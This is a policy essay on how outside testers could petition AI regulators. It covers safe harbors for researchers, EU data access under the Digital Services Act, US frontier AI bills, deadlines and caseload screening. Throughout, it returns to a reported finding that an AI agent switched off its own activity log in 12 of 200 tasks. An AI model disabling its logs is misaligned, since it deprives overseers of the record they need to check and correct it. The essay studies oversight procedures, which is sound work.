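A company's permission can't protect a tester from criminal law. In Britain it is a crime to create child sexual abuse images, even with AI, so a test that produced them could be a crime. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, a minister can now allow chosen organisations to possess image generators built to make such images, so that they can test them. An independent researcher without the minister's permission should not run such tests.

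### Proposed protections and who has adopted them

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise a "legal safe harbor", which would stop them from suing people who test their models in good faith, and a "technical safe harbor", which would protect those testers' accounts. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance or review suspensions.

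Attackers could pretend to be researchers, so the proposal would protect only people who could later show that they had followed the rules. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for blocking accounts, because a company may have to decide while the suspicious activity is still going on.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposes a shared system for reporting flaws. Testers would use a standard form, and a coordinating body would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. This could help petitioners, because a dated report would show when a company learned of a problem.

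Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to sue good-faith testers and waives any terms of service that would restrict their testing. The promise covers unintended behaviour as well as security flaws, but only in the company's own systems and only if the tester reports the research to the company. It doesn't expressly rule out suspending testers' accounts or offer an independent appeal. It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted it.

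OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research, according to CyberScoop. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to a third party without "notice" from the company, though it says it only wants to coordinate the timing. A regulator is a third party, so a researcher who relies on this policy should agree on the timing with Anthropic before filing a petition.

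Lawmakers have done less. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024) proposed federal protection for safety research, but Congress had not enacted it by late August 2026. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review, found that none of the ten bills, four of which had become law, protected independent testing. Several of the bills also require plans against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which gives developers a new reason to block requests that look like hacking. Connecticut's law limits this problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes security tests that a system's owner has approved.

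A draft federal bill would protect employees who report problems and create a role for independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California has enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on AI audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Audits and assessments could give petitioners more findings to cite if the results become public, but they don't replace a right to test AI systems themselves.

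### Company data under the Digital Services Act

Legal protection would not give testers access to a company's training data or internal tests. Among outsiders, only the EU's scientific panel has a formal way to request these under the AI Act. For other researchers, the best legal route to private company data is Article 40 of the DSA, which lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. A separate part of the article gives researchers without this approval, including those at non-profits, access to public data.

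Private data could show how many people used a feature without any problem, which is the biggest gap in user reports. But the approval process has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) recounts that one team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and Ireland's regulator refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven points, including the team's independence from commercial interests and its data security, even though two members had taken part in a pilot of the process.

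Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained data. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Applicants must also meet strict data security standards and apply separately for each platform.

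One of the first requests came from AlgorithmWatch, whose *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes its attempt to find out whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in early September, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using its approved access, but Bruns's later account suggests that it was still waiting.

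Researchers will soon be able to request data about ChatGPT as well. The European Commission classified it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is not yet clear how far the rules reach beyond ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chats may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. A researcher who applied in early January and waited as long as the TikTok team did would get an answer around the end of April.

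## How could a challenge procedure for AI be designed?

A good procedure would probably work like endangered species law, with a quick decision on whether a warning deserves a closer look, then more time to find out whether it is true. In the United States, none of the main AI bills seems to give outsiders a right to any answer.

### Proposals so far

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on private verification organisations, and MONITOR would also require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff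 announced MONITOR on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

FRONTIER comes closest to including outsiders. Its confidential channel for reporting incidents accepts submissions from "a frontier developer or member of the public" (*Congress moves at tech pace*). But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the July version, includes no duty to reply to these reports and no way for an outsider to request an emergency order. A developer that received such an order could demand a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify it, and then go to court. Outsiders would have no similar way to contest the government's failure to act.

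In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), SAFE's sponsors promised incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers but mentioned no right to petition. Hashim and colleagues don't mention one in any of the three bills either. The sponsors could still add one. SAFE is only a discussion draft, and the other two bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The U.S. Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would leave more of the design until later, because officials would test advanced models before recommending standards, licensing and oversight.

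Safety groups have not made a right to an answer a priority. In a September letter to Senate leaders, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition set out its minimum demands: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The coalition did not include a right to an answer, even though one signatory, Public Citizen, had waited 14 months for the Federal Election Commission to decide its petition on AI in campaigns.

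*How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) called for rights of public participation and access to information. In March 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed recognising "affected persons" in the AI Act and giving them a full set of remedies, Computer Weekly reported. The final Act lets anyone complain but does not entitle them to a reasoned reply. The legal scholars Micklitz and Sartor point out that the Act leaves companies to organise much of their own compliance, so authorities need ways to discover breaches. Outsiders could help with this.

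The most detailed advice on answering petitions dates from 2014, when the legal scholars Jason Schwartz and Richard Revesz studied rulemaking petitions for the Administrative Conference of the United States. They found that some officials didn't know their own agency's procedures. Petitioners complained of slow replies, poor communication and refusals that rarely dealt with the substance of the petition.

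The Conference recommended that each agency publish a written procedure, name a contact person and set a target for replying, such as six, 12 or 18 months. An agency that missed its target should explain why and set a new one. Agencies should also keep a public log of petitions and avoid "reflexively" blaming a refusal on limited resources or other priorities.

This was at least the Conference's third attempt. It had recommended basic procedures in 1986, and in 1995 it suggested that Congress or the president impose deadlines if necessary. Yet by 2014 few agencies had official procedures, so advice alone is unlikely to be enough for AI.

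### Who may file, and with how much proof

An open channel lets regulators receive warnings from people nobody thought to approve, such as Justine May, whose letter about her tyres led to a safety rule. The main risk is too many petitions. Few people petition about cars or chemicals, but anyone can now use AI to produce a long, technical petition in minutes. Limiting the channel to approved organisations would keep the number down, but everyone else would have to find one to sponsor them.

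A regulator could instead accept filings from anyone and require evidence that its staff can check quickly. The Administrative Conference recommends telling petitioners in advance what data would be useful. For AI, the regulator could do this with a standard form based on the university team's evidence file. An honest tester already has this information, and staff could rerun a sample of the tests to check for invented results.

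The standard of proof could range from the EU panel's "reason to suspect" to the EPA's requirement that chemical petitioners show why a rule is necessary. The university team found that the agent it tested switched off its activity log in 12 of 200 tasks. This finding would meet the first standard but probably not the second, because the developer holds most of the evidence about the cause and about harm to real users.

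A low standard of evidence is unfair to a developer if regulators can take its product off the market on suspicion alone. The procedure should therefore require more evidence for more burdensome steps. Reason to suspect a danger could be enough to make the developer preserve its records and answer questions, while restricting the model would require evidence that the danger is probably real.

### How long the regulator has

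AI developers replace their products much faster than carmakers do. Between May and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how many major models a developer would release before the petitioner got an answer, assuming one release every three months.

| Time to answer | Example | New models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | AI Office's decision on a qualified alert | 0 |
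| 90 days | EPA's limit for chemical petitions | About 1 |
| 120 days | NHTSA's limit for vehicle petitions | 1 |
| 6 months | Shortest target suggested by the Administrative Conference | 2 |
| 18 months | Longest target suggested by the Administrative Conference | 6 |
| 1,254 days | NHTSA's answer to Ronald Belt's Tesla petition | 13 |

Even the Conference's shortest target looks too slow for a fault in a particular model. The bills also involve long delays. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". FRONTIER would give large developers up to a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks, according to PolicyRisk, and outsiders need those documents to check a company's conduct.

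A new version of a model may have the same fault as the old one, because developers often reuse data and training methods. A challenge should therefore carry over to later versions until the developer shows that those versions don't have the fault. Otherwise a company could end an inquiry by renaming the model.

The timetable could have two stages. If the university team files on 1 March, the regulator would have until 15 March to decide whether the finding is plausible and serious enough to pursue. If it is, the regulator would have another 90 days, until 13 June, to investigate and publish a decision. It could extend the inquiry once if the developer was slow to supply data or the tests proved difficult, but it would have to publish its reasons. The developer would probably release one new model in that time.

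With a two-week limit, staff may refuse any petition they don't have time to understand. Requiring them to respond to the petitioner's main evidence when they refuse would make this harder. The regulator could also let petitioners correct a weak filing, since the Conference encourages officials to talk to petitioners before and after they file.

### When the regulator misses the date

The Conference's remedy for a missed target is for the agency to explain the delay and set a new date. This takes little effort and keeps the petitioner informed, but an agency that faces no other consequence can keep postponing.

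In chemicals regulation, petitioners can treat a regulator's silence as a refusal and challenge it in court. This seems to work, at least when they can afford a lawyer. A scientist working alone may not be able to afford one, and a lawsuit could easily last longer than an AI model stays on sale.

At the first stage, an inquiry could instead open automatically if the regulator did not respond to a filing within two weeks. This would help people without lawyers, but it would also reward anyone who sent enough filings to overwhelm the staff. The automatic step should therefore be small, such as ordering the developer to preserve records and answer a standard set of questions. A missed deadline alone should never lead to restrictions on a model, because the developer would then be penalized for the regulator's delay.

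### Who reviews the challenge

At the NRC, staff may have to judge complaints about their own earlier work. The same conflict could arise under SAFE. Evaluators who work inside a company and tested a model before its release would be the best informed to judge a challenge, but they would also be the most embarrassed by it.

Private verifiers have a different conflict of interest, because the developers they check also hire them. Under FRONTIER, each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of determining that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that also relies on outside evaluators. Developers could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety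 Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But an evaluator that keeps finding problems could lose next year's contract. FRONTIER's sponsors seem aware of this, since their bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so there may soon be evidence on how well private auditing works.

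A separate panel of scientists avoids both conflicts, but it needs time to learn how a model works and has to get its data from someone else. A cheaper option is to give the first decision to staff who had no part in approving the model, while letting them question colleagues who did. Petitioners who lost could then ask a different reviewer to review the decision. The regulator would need enough specialists for two teams, which a new agency may not have.

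### Steps to take before the inquiry ends

The most useful early step, and one of the least burdensome, is for the regulator to order the developer to keep a copy of the model, its settings and the relevant logs. Otherwise, the evidence may disappear before anyone looks at it. The regulator can then ask questions, run its own tests, warn users, restrict a feature, or suspend the whole model.

Testing can settle questions that outsiders can't, such as whether a dangerous answer came from the model or from a failed filter. The European Commission's draft procedure for enforcing the AI Act would give evaluators access to model weights, the computers that run the model, and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, supported this access in its comments on the draft. Developers have good reason to worry about it,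 because leaked weights could let criminals run the model without safeguards. Evaluators could reduce that risk by working on the developer's own computers.

FRONTIER has a detailed plan for the most drastic step, suspending or restricting a model. The Commerce Secretary could do this for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. These time limits protect the developer from a temporary measure becoming permanent by default.

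But the threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk under FRONTIER means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. The university team's missing logs would not meet either threshold. A challenge procedure therefore needs milder measures for smaller dangers, such as requiring the developer to tell customers about the fault.

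### What to publish

The Conference's public log would record when each petition arrived and when the agency decided it or expected to decide it. Petitioners could use such a log to check whether someone had already raised the same problem, and researchers could calculate success rates without searching for replies one by one, as Walters had to.

AI filings can contain information that a regulator should not publish, such as a prompt that gets a model to help make a weapon. An unproven accusation could also hurt a company's sales. The regulator could publish the subject and date of each challenge immediately, and its decision and reasons later. It could keep dangerous details confidential for the usual 90 days so that the developer can fix the fault. If the fix takes longer, the regulator will have to judge whether the benefit of warning users outweighs the risk of helping attackers.

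Secrecy to protect a company's reputation is harder to justify once the inquiry is over. FRONTIER would require developers to publish their compliance audits with sensitive passages removed, and a regulator could publish its reasons for rejecting a challenge in the same way.

### Whether a court may review a refusal

American courts presume they can't review a refusal to investigate, so Congress would have to explicitly create a right to challenge one. It could let a judge decide the scientific question afresh, as in chemicals law. The fluoride case, still unresolved after ten years, suggests this would work badly for AI, because most of the models in a similar dispute would be obsolete by the final ruling.

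A narrower right would let a judge check only whether the regulator answered on time, considered the main evidence and gave reasons that the law allows. The judge could do this in weeks from a short file, without learning how the model works. But a petitioner who won might get only a better-written refusal, as often happens to environmental groups in the EU.

Court review is likely to be more useful if Congress limits the reasons a regulator can give for refusing a petition. If the regulator can always cite its priorities, a court has almost nothing to review. A law could require the regulator to decide first whether the evidence meets the standard, and only then whether it has more urgent work. A petitioner refused because of more urgent work would at least have a public finding that the concern was plausible, which could help in a lawsuit or a news story.

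FRONTIER would send developers' appeals to the federal district court in Washington. Congress could send outsiders' cases there too, but outsiders would still need standing.

### Deterring abuse and sharing the costs

Most AI models need no approval that a rival could hold up, so developers have much less temptation than brand-name drug companies had to use challenges to delay competitors. That would change under MONITOR, because a developer could challenge a competitor's model while the government was deciding whether to approve it. The challenge and the approval should be decided separately, and a challenge should delay a release only if the regulator itself finds a danger.

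Other safeguards are fairly simple. The regulator could require petitioners to disclose who funds them and certify that they have included unfavourable results, and could limit how many challenges each has open at once. Staff could combine duplicate challenges. Fines for misleading filings are riskier, because a fine that a large company would barely notice could ruin a graduate student, and the fear of being fined might deter honest testers.

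A filing fee would discourage mass submissions, but even a small one would keep out some people with good evidence. The regulator could refund the fee to everyone whose submission passed screening. Taxpayers could cover the cost of the inquiries, though a government hostile to the procedure could then weaken it by cutting its budget.

A levy on developers would give the regulator steadier funding and charge the companies whose products create the work. The levy should depend on a company's size, as FRONTIER's strictest duties do, rather than on the number of challenges against it. Otherwise, competitors could raise each other's bills by filing challenges. A levy might also make the regulator reluctant to harm the companies that fund it, so a legislature should fix the rate in advance.

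Petitioners have costs too, including testing and legal advice. Judges can already award these costs in chemical cases. For AI, the regulator could reimburse petitioners' reasonable testing costs when an inquiry confirms the fault they reported. This might attract people who search for trivial faults to make money, so reimbursement should depend on how serious the fault is.

### A caseload example

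This example uses invented numbers to show how screening affects a regulator's workload. Outsiders file 300 challenges a year, of which 5%, or 15, are well founded. Screening passes 90% of those and 15% of the other 285. About 56 challenges reach full review, and about 14 of these are well founded. At 150 hours each, full review takes about 8,400 hours, compared with 45,000 without screening.

If one employee works 1,500 hours a year, reviewing every filing would take 30 people. The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 just before its powers took effect. With screening, the procedure would need seven or eight people in all, including 3,000 hours for the screening itself at ten hours a filing.

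The next table changes one part of the example at a time. In the looser version, screening passes 97% of well-founded challenges and 40% of the rest. In the stricter version, it passes 60% of well-founded challenges and 5% of the rest. In the flood version, people use AI to send ten times as many challenges, but the number of well-founded ones stays at 15.

| Version | Full reviews | Well-founded challenges reviewed | Well-founded challenges lost | Hours of full review |
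|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 56 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 8,400 |
| No screening | 300 | 15 | 0 | 45,000 |
| Looser screening | 129 | 14.6 | 0.4 | 19,300 |
| Stricter screening | 23 | 9 | 6 | 3,500 |
| Better filings (20% well founded) | 90 | 54 | 6 | 13,500 |
| Flood of 3,000 filings | 461 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 69,200 |

The two kinds of screening error harm different people. When a true warning is rejected, the harm falls on people who use the product or live with its effects, and they may never learn that someone tried to warn the regulator. When a false one passes, the regulator loses staff time, the developer has to answer questions about a fault that doesn't exist, and other petitioners wait longer. In the original example, the regulator would spend about 6,400 hours a year fully reviewing 43 unfounded challenges.

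A regulator that considered only its own workload would choose the stricter screening, which saves almost 5,000 hours. But it would also miss four or five more true warnings every year, and nobody would count them. To estimate how many it was missing, the regulator could fully review a few rejected filings chosen at random. Twenty of these reviews would take 3,000 hours, so it might do this only every few years.

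The looser screening catches about one more true warning a year than the original, but it takes nearly 11,000 more hours of full review, roughly seven people's work for a year. That effort would be worthwhile if the warning concerned a fault that could kill hundreds of people, but not if it concerned missing invoices, so staff should screen more loosely when the alleged harm is severe.

The flood of filings is the hardest case. Even with the original screening rates, screening and full review would take about 99,000 hours, or 66 people. The regulator could use AI to sort the filings, but if the model came from a company it regulates, that company's product would help determine which complaints about the company were reviewed. It would be safer to rerun the petitioner's tests automatically and reject filings whose results don't reproduce, provided the sample is large enough to catch rare faults.

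### Three complete designs

These choices depend on one another, so it helps to compare whole procedures. The table gives one plausible version of each.

| | Open petition with a firm clock | Approved complainants | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Anyone | Organisations approved in advance | One-third of the panel's members |
| First step | Screening within 2 weeks | Full answer within 90 days | Inquiry must open within 2 weeks |
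| Evidence needed | Reason to suspect, with records that staff can check | A documented pattern of harm | Reason to suspect |
| Missed deadline | Developer must preserve records and answer questions | Court can order an answer | Panel can demand the developer's data itself |
| Failure it prevents | Regulator ignores an unknown expert | Weak filings overwhelm staff | A busy or defensive regulator refuses to look |
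| Failure it invites | Overload and hurried refusals | New problems find no sponsor | Panel is too cautious, or diverts staff to its own interests |

The university team could use the open petition on the day it finished its tests, and it would get a decision in two weeks. But its filing would be one of hundreds, and a tired official might mistake the 12 missing logs for an ordinary software bug, so this design depends most on good screening.

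Under the second design, the team would have to persuade an approved consumer or digital rights group to take up its finding. The group might strengthen the case by asking for more tests or adding reports from customers. Regulators seem to take such filings seriously, judging by British super-complaints. But preparing one can take months, and a group allowed only one complaint a year might prefer to use it on a problem that affects more of its members.

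The panel would suit the team best if one of its members already knew the team's work. Panel members could understand the finding without much explanation, and the regulator couldn't refuse their request to investigate. The EU's panel is the nearest existing body, but lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act to make the Commission investigate whenever the panel asked.

A panel can also fail because its members haven't been appointed. The Commission planned to rely on the EU panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained its full powers over models, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It didn't appoint the members until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those 12 months. A government that disliked a panel could likewise prevent alerts by leaving seats empty, which is much easier than abolishing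 a right that belongs to everyone.

Combining two designs would remove some of these weaknesses. Anyone could file, the regulator would decide within two weeks whether to open an inquiry, and a third of the panel could overrule a refusal. The panel would then spend its time on disputed cases instead of searching for problems, and an unknown researcher would have a second chance. However, the regulator might start refusing difficult cases to leave the decision to the panel, so the panel would need its own staff and a limit on how many inquiries it could compel each year.

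### The case for leaving regulators free

A good argument against all three designs is that a petitioner sees one risk, while a regulator can compare all the risks it knows about, including some it can't discuss publicly. The Administrative Conference warned that petitions can weaken an agency's control over its agenda and use up scarce resources, and it wanted agencies to keep the final say over their priorities. The problems outsiders choose may also reflect what they can test or what their donors care about. They can easily find faults in a public chatbot, but they couldn't test a model that a company uses only internally, where the dangers could be much worse.

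The caseload example gives a rough test of this argument. Including screening, the regulator spends about 850 hours for each well-founded challenge it reviews. If its staff could find an equally serious fault in less time by testing models themselves, the challenges would be a poor use of their hours. Nobody has measured this for AI. The answer probably depends on the kind of fault, since a regulator with full access should be better at finding hidden abilities, while thousands of users should be better at finding rare failures in everyday tasks.

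But letting agencies set their own priorities has also worked poorly. Walters finds that agencies mostly use petitions to make small fixes, and concludes that petitions will rarely lead to major change unless the institution itself changes significantly. An agency that doesn't have to answer petitions can ignore them without showing that its other work was more important.

As a compromise, the regulator could reserve a fixed share of staff time for outside challenges. A fifth of a 36-person unit is about seven people, or 10,800 hours a year, slightly less than the original example requires. Once those hours ran out, the regulator would take the most serious cases first and publish a list of those still waiting. Some petitioners would get late answers, but legislators could see how large the backlog was and decide whether to pay for more staff.
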